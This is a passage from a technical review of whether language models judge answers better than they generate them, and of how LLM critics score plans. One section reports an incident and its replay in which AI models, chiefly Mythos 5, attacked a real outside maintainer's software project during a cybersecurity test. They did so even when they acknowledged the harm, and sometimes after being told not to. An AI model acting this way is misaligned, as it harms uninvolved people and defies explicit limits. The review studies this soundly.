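Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. On two collections of math problems, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), gained nothing from nearly all the methods of asking for a judgment, and some got worse. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model, but the plain gap showed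 no such trend.

Two other tasks gave results that the complexity argument does not predict. On the first, trivia, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, and filtering by its own judgments changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had predicted this, because reviewing an answer adds little to the factual knowledge the model used to produce it.

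The second was sudoku on a four-by-four grid, where checking means looking for repeated digits. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved about 9 percent of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to about 26 percent, a far bigger improvement than on math. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues offer a guess, made after seeing the results, that the training text contains many examples of people checking math but few of people checking sudoku, so only the largest models can work out how to check a sudoku. This explanation fits the retrieval objection, at least for the smaller models. The result is also a weak test of complexity theory, which implies little about grids this small.

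Training can shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, perhaps because they had rejected rare but correct ones. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues had three small models answer math questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained them using the last answer as a reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the problem set, and the average gap shrank by 26 to 40 percent. A shrinking gap can therefore be a good sign if the cause is a better generator.

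*The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), by West and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that models are better at judging than at generating. It proposed that a model can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text, and several other systems on images. The models often beat people at producing answers, but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a set. They also sometimes got simple questions about their own output wrong.

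This is a comparison with people, so it does not show that the models were worse at judging than at generating. A model could be better at judging than at generating and still show the paradox if the difference is larger in people.

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether models judge better than they generate in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024). They had each model produce several answers and then choose the best. They compared the accuracy of its choices with the average accuracy of the answers it was choosing from, which is close to the gap that Song and colleagues measure. The models, which included the Llama 2 family and GPT-3.5, were not reliably better at choosing than at answering.

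All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models. The papers also disagree less than they seem to. Song and colleagues, too, found gaps near or below zero for small models and for trivia, so one would expect mixed results from the mix of models and tasks that Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

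In the table above, the critic made the same share of errors with both generators, but in practice it probably wouldn't. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each critic read a question and a worked answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Where possible, half of the answers it read were right.

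The critics were much worse at catching the errors of strong generators. On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If half of the answers were right and the critic approved 95 percent of the right ones in both cases, keeping only the approved answers would raise accuracy from 50 to 75 percent for the weaker generator, but only to 53 percent for the stronger one.

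Zhou and colleagues examined the answers to find out why. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason correctly from there, so every later line is consistent with the mistake. The four-step blocks plan is a little like this, since it overlooks the yellow block on top of red.

The critics rejected more correct answers on harder questions, but difficulty had little consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39 percent of the false rejections on the harder math problems, the critic had made a mistake in its own solution.

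That habit undermines the usual argument from complexity theory that checking is easier, which assumes that a checker can follow a given solution without finding one itself. A critic that starts by finding its own solution loses that advantage, and will probably fail on many of the problems it cannot solve. This would also help explain why a critic's accuracy closely tracked its own problem-solving ability on questions of medium difficulty.

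On hard questions, meaning those that most models get wrong, better problem solvers were hardly better critics. In math, their accuracy as critics leveled off at around 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. In verbal reasoning, critics did worse than guessing on hard questions. A question can be hard because it has a plausible wrong answer, and a critic that accepts that answer will approve the mistakes and reject the rare correct solution.

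Filtering with GPT-4o helped weak and medium generators most. On one group of fairly easy math problems, it cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Strong generators never improved by more than about 10 points, and GPT-4o was barely more useful for them than a critic with 7 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues found the same loss of error detection in models that reason at length before answering, and in a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. The study shows that a critic has no single error rate, so anyone who replaces a planner's generator with a better one has to measure the critic again.

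The finding is compatible with the growth Song and colleagues saw in the relative gap. They also found that the gap shrinks when the generator gets stronger and the critic stays the same. In self-critique, the generator and critic get stronger together, so whether the gap grows depends on which improvement has the larger effect.

### Facts a model recognizes but can't recall

Whether a model judges factual answers better than it generates them depends on how often the fact appeared in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual gaps between judging and generating from *computational* ones, as in sudoku, and *aesthetic* ones, as when someone recognizes great prose but can't write it. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion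 parameters, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They then asked the models either to supply an answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") or to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. Early in training, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance while almost never giving the right answer itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The model's error in predicting the training text, the usual measure of training progress, fell smoothly throughout and did not reveal the gap.

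The gap opened again when Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognize them faded more slowly. After training on a new cure for the same disease, the models gave the new cure when asked, but they accepted both the old cure and the new one as correct. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old cure was now wrong. A critic with this problem could approve a plan that relies on an outdated fact, even if it would not write such a plan itself.

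The same stages appeared in two families of commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. Davidson and colleagues asked the models about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a great deal about stock index prices and almost nothing about winning lottery numbers, and recent events get more coverage than old ones. When an answer had very little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognize it. With moderate coverage they recognized it better than they recalled it, and with a lot they could do both.

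When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half of the time. It accepted 80 percent of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones, for an average of 84 percent. This gap of about 34 points overstates the difference between judging and producing, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the model gets 0.68 for judging and about 0.5 for producing, which makes the gap about half as wide. Giving the model more time to reason didn't close it.

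This is compatible with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, because the model was judging different things. In Song and colleagues' experiment, it judged its own answers. If it has wrongly learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it will write "Sydney" and then probably approve it. In the experiments with invented facts and basketball scores, both the right and the wrong answers came from outside. A model can recognize "Canberra" as the right answer even if it couldn't have produced it, and the wrong answers weren't necessarily ones the model was likely to give.

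For planning, this is a reason to expect a model to critique its own plans less well than another model's, at least when the mistake comes from not knowing something. A model that forgot about the ink when it planned to wipe the table might think of it on seeing a plan that moves the letter first, but another model would have to propose that plan.

### Learning to judge without learning to produce

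These experiments compare abilities that models already have. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can also become a reliable judge of a task it cannot do at all, even when it uses the same probabilities to judge and to generate.

Their result concerns a particular way of getting a score out of a language model. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and produces a new model $\pi$. The score of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ depends on how much more probable the answer has become:

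$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. A high score for an answer means that the model has become more likely to write it. It seems to follow that a model which gives high scores to correct answers must also have learned to produce them, and some researchers had suspected that this extra burden made such models worse judges.

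The score, however, depends on a ratio of probabilities. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, and training makes each correct answer 20 times as probable while barely changing the probabilities of wrong ones. The scores now separate right from wrong perfectly, but the chance of writing a correct answer is still only 20 in a trillion. In general, Razin and colleagues show that a model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a chance that was negligible before training can remain negligible afterward.

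Razin and colleagues tested whether a language model can judge better than it generates, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Like graph colorings, these routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B, a small model with one billion parameters, on pairs of routes, one correct and one not. On new networks, the model scored the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of pairs. When they asked it to produce routes, none were correct, even for the networks it had trained on.

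The theorem shows that such a judge can exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Training did find one in the experiment, though the model only had to rank two given routes and was trained specifically for that. An ordinary language model asked to comment on a plan has had no such training for the task at hand. Still, the result shows that a model's failure to produce a good plan doesn't prove that it can't recognize one.

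### Judging an attack and carrying it out

A model may also be able to make a judgment but not use it when it acts. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which was running the test, reported that no real-world harm resulted. In October, AISI published a replay of the incident in a simulated environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay in detail.

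A model that works on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the model was on the real internet. With each version of the summary, they let the model continue the task while another program imitated the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

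After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

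The models could make the right judgment but often didn't make it while working on the task. This isn't a generation-verification gap in Song and colleagues' sense, because leaving the maintainer alone takes no skill, so the attacks don't show that the models were unable to produce a harmless plan. They explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 discussed who the maintainer was, it often concluded on poor grounds that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

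The replay gives some support to using a separate critic, even if the critic is the same model. When asked directly about harm, the model gave a correct answer that it did not reach, or did not act on, while pursuing its goal. But the question has to raise the right issue, and the critic needs the right facts. With fewer than about four additions, Mythos 5 usually failed to answer even the direct question correctly, so asking it might not have stopped the original attack.

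What the critic reads also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's bad justifications for its actions can mislead a monitor. A critic that sees only the proposed action and the known facts might catch a problem that it would excuse after reading the generator's explanation.

### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

The gap depends on the model, and on whose answers it is judging, as well as on the task.

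| Kind of task | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with an easy check, for a model that has learned the check | Large | Razin and colleagues: 99.3% of pairs ranked correctly, no correct route produced. Song and colleagues: sudoku accuracy up from 9% to 26% in a large model |
| Facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times, when someone else proposes the answer | Clear, but smaller after correcting for guessing | Davidson and colleagues: 84% of scores judged correctly, 50% recalled |
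| Math problems of moderate difficulty | Largest for weak and medium generators, small for strong ones | Zhou and colleagues: the same critic catches 68% of a weak generator's errors and 17% of a strong one's |
| Trivia, when a model judges its own answers | Close to zero | Song and colleagues: less than one point at every size |
| Facts that are very well covered or hardly covered at all | Small or absent | Davidson and colleagues: models can do both or neither |
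| Math, for very small models | Zero or negative | Song and colleagues: no gain from nearly all ways of judging |
| Verbal reasoning questions that most models get wrong | Reversed | Zhou and colleagues: critics do worse than guessing |

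## How a score is obtained from a language model

How good a judge a model appears to be depends partly on how researchers ask for its judgment. Song and colleagues, for example, got steadier results from some ways of asking than from others. Most of the methods still in use go back to systems from 2022 and 2023. Those systems used language models that are long out of date, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models.

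### Likelihood of the action text

A language model gives every piece of text a probability, so a planner can score possible next actions without asking the model a question. The planner compares how likely the model is to write each action. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a robot system that uses this method. The robot worked in an office kitchen and had a set of trained skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". SayCan gave a user's instruction to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and computed how likely PaLM was to continue with each description.

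An action can be a likely next line of text and still be impossible in the room. SayCan therefore multiplies the language model's probability by an estimate of the robot's chance of success if it tries the skill now. A separate network makes this estimate from the robot's current view. Ahn and colleagues trained it on attempts at the skills, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. For an instruction $i$, a situation $s$ and a skill with description $\ell$, the score is

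$$p(\ell \mid i) \times p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell).$$

This is proportional to the chance that the skill advances the task, assuming a failed skill achieves nothing and a successful one helps with probability $p(\ell \mid i)$.

Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, three of the options might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
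|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would send the robot to pick up a sponge it can't see. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot does that first. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. The sponge is now in view, so the chance of picking it up is much higher. The process repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

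Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84 percent of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74 percent of the instructions. Without the success estimate, only 67 percent of the plans were correct. When they instead let PaLM write plans freely and matched each line to the most similar skill, 74 percent of the plans were correct. Scoring skills by likelihood alone was therefore no better than ordinary generation, which makes sense because both use the same probabilities. SayCan's advantage came from the success estimate, which contained information about the room that PaLM didn't have.

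Likelihood also depends on wording. The probability of a description is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long descriptions tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token description scores 0.125 and a six-token description scores 0.016, even if the actions they describe are equally good. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens reduces this effect, but a familiar phrase will still score higher than an unusual one for the same action.

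About two thirds of SayCan's planning errors came from the language model. On long tasks it often stopped early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues found that the model handled negation better if PaLM first wrote a sentence explaining what the user wanted and SayCan then scored the skills with that sentence in the text. They illustrate this with a few successful runs.

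### Ranking plans from a search program

SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills. For more complex plans, a system must first assemble the candidates. In Pangu, the system introduced in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022), an ordinary search program assembles them and the language model only scores them. The design rests on the claim that language models are better used to judge candidates than to generate them.

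Pangu was tested on questions about Freebase, a database with 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. For example, it had to find the software that belongs to both the "continuous integration" and the "build automation" genres. A plan is a small program that looks up the answer. A search program starts from the entities mentioned in the question, looks up how the database connects them to other things, and lists the possible first pieces of a plan. The language model scores how well each piece fits the question. The search program keeps the best pieces and extends them, and the model scores the extended plans. The search stops when extending the plans doesn't produce a higher score than the best one so far. Every candidate is sure to run, because the search program builds it from connections that exist in the database.

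The stopping rule works only if a correct partial plan scores higher than wrong plans of the same length and higher than its own shorter beginnings, and the complete plan scores highest of all. Gu and colleagues trained smaller models to score plans in this order. With Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, they used the probability of the candidate plan given the question as the score and relied on solved examples in the prompt. This is riskier because extra tokens tend to lower a probability, while the rule needs correct extensions to raise the score.

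Pangu set new records on two of three question collections with BERT-base, which was a small model even in 2022. It also needed very little training. Gu and colleagues say this is because judging is "much easier for LMs to learn than the generative task".

Their comparisons support this only in part. With few training examples, Pangu easily beat a system that used the same language model to write the programs, but mainly because most of that system's programs were invalid. This shows the value of having valid candidates, which Pangu's search program provides. ArcaneQA is a more informative comparison because it also writes programs token by token, but under constraints that keep them valid. Pangu still did better with the same BERT model. On the software question, ArcaneQA's program covered only one of the two genres. A system that writes one token at a time can't easily recover from an early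 mistake, while Pangu compares larger pieces. Even so, Pangu's search program handled much of what a generator normally does, so the result doesn't show how hard judging is on its own. On questions very similar to the training questions, Pangu did slightly worse than the best generators.

Pangu took about twice as much time and memory as ArcaneQA. Its work grows with the number of candidates, which can be large, while a generator's work grows with the length of the plan. The method also needs a program that can list the valid next steps. Listing them is easy in Blocksworld, but the language model still has to recognize that picking up the blue block, though valid, is a bad start.

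### The probability of "Yes"

A more direct method is to show the model a finished plan and ask whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. Chen and colleagues scored programs this way, including some that queried databases and others that solved school math problems. The method takes little compute because the model produces only one token.

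Even this simple score involves some arbitrary choices. OpenAI's service returned only the five most likely tokens to Chen and colleagues. If "Yes" was among them, they used its probability. If only "No" was, they used one minus its probability, and if neither was, they used zero. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "Yes", 0.35 to "No" and the rest to other words. Their score is 0.45, which looks like a mild rejection even though "Yes" is the most likely answer. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" would give 0.56.

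Such differences matter little for ranking plans but a lot for yes-or-no verdicts. In Chen and colleagues' tests on math problems, CodeLlama-13B, an open model, scored the correct program above the wrong one in 62 percent of pairs, so its scores contained some information. But on a standard measure of yes-or-no accuracy, it got the same result as the smaller CodeLlama-7B on the math problems and on both database collections, probably because each model gave the same verdict on every program in a collection. GPT-4-Turbo did well on both measures in math, but on the database questions it was much better at ranking than at giving verdicts.

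The score can also respond to the wrong features of the text. When Chen and colleagues asked CodeLlama-13B to fix its math programs, it often copied the program and added explanations in plain English. The explanations used words from the math problem, which raised the "Yes" score even though the result no longer ran. After several rounds of corrections, only 10 percent of the answers were right, compared with 39 percent when the model wrote one program. Checking whether each program ran raised the figure from 10 to 42 percent.

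A critic that answers with a single token also can't write down the situation after each action, which matters more as plans get longer.

### Verbal grades

A planner can ask the model for a grade in words and turn it into a number, instead of reading probabilities. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used such grades to guide a tree search with GPT-4. Its best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

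At each step, GPT-4 proposed several possible equations. A second prompt then showed GPT-4 the numbers each equation would leave and asked it to rate their chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" (or "likely") or "impossible". The prompt encouraged GPT-4 to try a few combinations, which quickly shows that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, or to notice when numbers are too small, such as 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 graded each option three times, and the search kept the best five.

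This method solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games, while GPT-4 solved 4 percent when it wrote out one solution step by step. The search generated about as much text per game as 100 separate attempts would, so a fairer comparison is with 100 attempts. When Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of 100 separate attempts was right, the rate was 49 percent. A perfect critic choosing among those 100 finished solutions could have done no better, so the search gained from judging partial solutions early. About 60 percent of the single attempts had already gone wrong at the first equation.

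Yao and colleagues also swapped GPT-4 for the weaker GPT-3.5 in each role:

| | GPT-3.5 grades | GPT-4 grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 proposes | 64% | 74% |

A better critic added 10 to 12 points, while a better generator added 43 to 45. In this game, the critic looks at three numbers at most, so even a weak model can often grade them usefully. The critic can't help if none of the proposed equations leads to a solution.

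The scale used to convert words to numbers can change which option wins, and the words themselves don't determine which scale is right. Suppose one option gets "sure", "impossible" and "impossible", and another gets "maybe" three times. If "sure" counts as 10, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0, the first option wins by 10 to 3. If "sure" counts as 2 instead and the others stay the same, the second wins by 3 to 2.

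In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiment, wrong grades could make the search discard good partial solutions. GPT-4 judged whether each unfilled clue still had a possible answer, and the search abandoned a partial solution if any clue was judged "impossible". Sometimes GPT-4 rejected a correct word because it was rare. For instance, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typo. If eight clues remain and GPT-4 wrongly rejects each with a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, the search will discard about a third of the good partial solutions. The grades were still useful overall. Without them, the share of correct words fell from 60 to about 42 percent, although the search then found solutions to three puzzles that it had missed before.

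### Written checks and majority votes

Most current critics write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This takes more computation, but it lets the model follow the plan step by step and leaves a comment that the generator can use. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a critic for AI agents that operate computers by clicking and typing. The critic reads the task, the agent's earlier actions, a screenshot and the agent's proposed next action, then writes a reason followed by "Yes" or "No".

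A critic's reason and verdict don't always agree. During training, Wu and colleagues saw the model write reasons that supported an action and then reject it. They added a reward for consistency, based partly on counts of approving words such as "valid" and disapproving words such as "incorrect" in the reason. This may make the reasons easier to trust, but a consistent critic can still be wrong in both the reason and the verdict. With the finished critic, one computer-using agent's success rate on a standard test rose from 29.2 to 31.0 percent.

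A model's output varies from one run to the next, so its verdict can vary too. A common remedy is to run the check several times and take the majority verdict. If five independent verdicts are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. The share of approvals also serves as a score, so a plan approved four times out of five ranks above one approved three times.

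But the verdicts of one model are seldom independent. If the model hasn't learned that a wet cloth smears ink, all five checks will probably miss the problem. Voting also makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. If each verdict is right only 40 percent of the time, even independent verdicts give a majority of five that is right only 32 percent of the time. This can happen in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found critics that did worse than guessing on hard verbal questions.

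### Single scores and comparisons

All the methods above can score a single plan, but a critic can also compare several plans and choose the best. Yao and colleagues tested this on a writing task in which GPT-4 had to plan and write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4 wrote five plans, compared them in writing and voted five times for the most promising one. It then chose among five finished passages in the same way. Some of the paper's authors compared the resulting passages blind with ones GPT-4 had written from a single plan. They preferred the passages chosen by voting in 41 of 100 pairs and the single-plan passages in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equal.

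Comparison suits this kind of task because coherence has no obvious scale. It is hard to say whether a plan for a passage deserves a 6 or a 7, but often easy to see that one plan connects the sentences and another doesn't. Comparing plans side by side also means the critic doesn't have to apply the same standard across separate readings.

Wu and colleagues had their computer-use critic score each action separately because a comparison forces the critic to prefer one of two actions, even if both are useless. For example, if an agent is considering clicking a dead link or scrolling down when already at the bottom of a page, a critic that scores each action separately can reject both and make the agent look for a third.

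The number of comparisons also grows quickly as plans are added. Scoring ten plans takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45. A knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best plan. The order in which the plans appear can affect the model's choice, so a careful planner runs each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. The results may also be inconsistent, with plan A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

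A planner can use comparisons to pick the best of several acceptable plans, but to decide whether any plan is good enough to carry out, it needs a score or verdict on each plan by itself. The two methods also combine well, since the planner can remove bad plans using individual verdicts and then choose among the rest by comparing them.

### A critic trained on altered plans

The critics so far are mostly prompted general-purpose models. Training a dedicated critic is hard mainly because plans with reliable labels are hard to find. Wu and colleagues, for instance, point out that records of computer use consist mostly of correct actions, and that when an agent fails a task, it is hard to tell which step caused the failure. They made wrong examples by altering correct ones, such as by repeating a click or ending the task too soon.

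In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied a similar idea to everyday activities such as cooking. They trained a model on descriptions of about 180,000 videos. One part of their system, the *world model*, predicts in words what each action will change, for example that preheating a skillet makes it hot and ready for eggs. The other part, the critic, takes the goal and the predicted sequence of actions and changes as input and returns a number called the *cost*, which should be low when the sequence makes progress toward the goal.

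To train the critic, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues took part of a sequence from a video and altered it in three ways. Suppose the goal is to make tea and the sequence so far is "fill the kettle, boil the water".

| Version | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original part | fill the kettle, boil the water | $C_{base}$ |
| With a valid next step | fill the kettle, boil the water, pour it over the tea leaves | $C_{good}$ |
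| With a step from an unrelated task | fill the kettle, boil the water, sand the shelf | $C_{bad}$ |
| With the steps shuffled | boil the water, fill the kettle | $C_{shuffled}$ |

Nobody has to label these examples, because the way a program made each one determines how it should rank:

$$C_{good} < C_{base} < C_{bad} \quad \text{and} \quad C_{base} < C_{shuffled}.$$

Training works on pairs. Write $C_+$ for the cost of the better sequence in a pair and $C_-$ for the cost of the worse one. The critic learns by making the following loss as small as possible:

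$$L = \max(0,\; m + C_+ - C_-)^2 + \lambda\,(C_+^2 + C_-^2),$$

with a margin $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. (The paper prints a minus sign before the first term. This must be a misprint, since it would reward the critic for ranking the pair the wrong way round.) Suppose the critic gives the longer tea sequence a cost of 0.2 and the original 0.5. The order is right, but the difference is only 0.3, so the first term is $(1 + 0.2 - 0.5)^2 = 0.49$. It reaches zero only when the better sequence costs at least 1 less. The second term keeps the costs near zero. Without it, adding 100 to every cost would make no difference to the loss.

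When planning, the system generates several candidate plans, and the world model predicts the result of each. The critic assigns a cost to each predicted sequence $\tau_k$, and the system keeps the plan with the lowest:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k\, C(\text{goal}, \tau_k).$$

If three plans have costs of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, the second is selected because its cost is the lowest. The critic evaluates only the world model's predictions, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the skillet will be hot, the critic may give a low cost to a plan that leaves the eggs raw.

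To test the critic, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues gave it complete plans with irrelevant steps added at the end and had it assign a cost after every step. They counted the critic as correct if the cost was lowest after the last step of the original plan.

| Source of the plans | Trained critic | Best of six general text-comparison models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own video data | 96.9% | 67.3% | 8.8% |
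| An outside collection of written plans | 50.0% | 49.3% | 12.1% |

The first result is impressive for a model with one billion parameters, but the test closely resembles the training, in which the critic also learned to penalize steps from unrelated tasks. On the outside plans, the critic was hardly better than a general model eight times its size. One likely reason is that those plans list actions without describing the changes they cause. When the researchers removed such descriptions from their own data, accuracy fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent, and on one set of kitchen videos it fell from 90 to 64 percent. In another test, on captions of unfamiliar videos, the critic picked the correctly ordered plan out of four in 45 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

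The choice of altered plans also limits what the critic can learn. A step from an unrelated task is usually easy to spot, and real planners seldom make such mistakes. The four-step blocks plan from earlier contains only relevant steps in a sensible order, but it fails because it never moves the yellow block. None of the three alterations removes a necessary step. Shuffling can also produce a good plan, for example by swapping "chop the onions" and "chop the tomatoes". The finished critic's training wasn't entirely free of labels, because it also used other data, including collections in which people or models had marked one answer as better than another.

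Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues report that planning with the critic improved the system's score on Elo, a rating system from chess, by 27 percent over planning without it. Five people compared 550 pairs of plans from different systems, and each system gained or lost points depending on which plan they preferred. The version that used the critic to choose among 20 plans reached 1261 points, and the version that the paper's summary treats as planning without the critic reached 992.

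The percentage means little, because Elo scores have no natural zero. Every system started at 1000 points, and if they had all started at 2000, the same difference would have been a gain of 13.5 percent. The difference in points is more useful. A system that leads by $D$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

which is about 82 percent for the 269 points here.

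It is also unclear what this lead measures. The paper states that the version with 992 points used a critic that *maximized* the cost, meaning it chose the plan the critic rated worst. If that is correct, the comparison shows that people's preferences broadly agree with the critic's, but it probably overstates the benefit of adding the critic, since an ordinary plan should on average be better than the worst of 20.

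### Cost, calibration and wording

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often plans with that score are valid. For example, a score of 0.8 is calibrated if about 80 percent of the plans that receive it are valid. None of these methods guarantees calibrated scores.

| Method | Cost | Calibration | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the action text | Low for each action, but every action needs a score | Poor, since it measures how likely the text is | High: length and familiar phrasing change the score |
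| Scoring plans from a search program | Grows with the number of candidates | Needs only the right order, including between short and long plans | Lower, since the program writes all candidates in one format |
| Probability of "Yes" | One token for each plan | Looks like a chance of being correct, but can be far off | High: depends on the question and on text that echoes the task |
| Verbal grades | A short answer for each plan, often repeated | Depends on the numbers chosen for the words | Depends on how the model understands words such as "likely" |
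| Written check with a majority vote | High: a long answer, several times over | The share of approvals can be near 100% for a shared mistake | Lower for random variation, but errors common to all the checks remain |
| Comparison of plans | High if every pair needs a judgment | Gives no information on whether the best plan is good enough | The order of the plans can matter |
| Specially trained critic | Expensive to train, cheap to use | Costs have no fixed meaning | Accuracy falls when plans have an unfamiliar format |

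How much calibration matters depends on how the planner uses the score. Re-ranking only requires scores that put the plans in the right order. SayCan requires more because it multiplies the language model's probability for a skill by the probability that the robot can carry it out. If the language model is overconfident, the skill it scores highest can be chosen even when the robot is unlikely to succeed. Calibration also matters for a loop that stops when a plan scores above 0.99, because the loop's reliability depends on how often plans that the critic scores that highly are correct.

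A planner's developers can measure how well the model's scores match the actual rate of valid plans by scoring a few hundred plans whose validity they already know. If only 60 percent of the plans that score about 0.9 are valid, they can treat a 0.9 as a 0.6. But this correction may not hold for plans from a different generator.

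## How accurate a critic must be for search to help

How far a planner can trust a critic's approval depends on the plans as well as on the critic. Suppose a share $p$ of the generator's plans is right, and the critic accepts right plans at a rate $a$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The share of accepted plans that are right, known as the critic's *precision*, is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

Take a critic that accepts 98 percent of right plans and 20 percent of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 plans for easier tasks and 1,000 for harder ones:

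| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that are right | 40% | 5% |
| Plans the critic accepts | 392 right, 120 wrong | 49 right, 190 wrong |
| Accepted plans that are right | 77% | 21% |

The critic is the same in both columns, but on the harder tasks about four in five of its approvals are mistakes. A developer who tested it only on easier tasks would overestimate how well it does on the harder ones, where people most want help.

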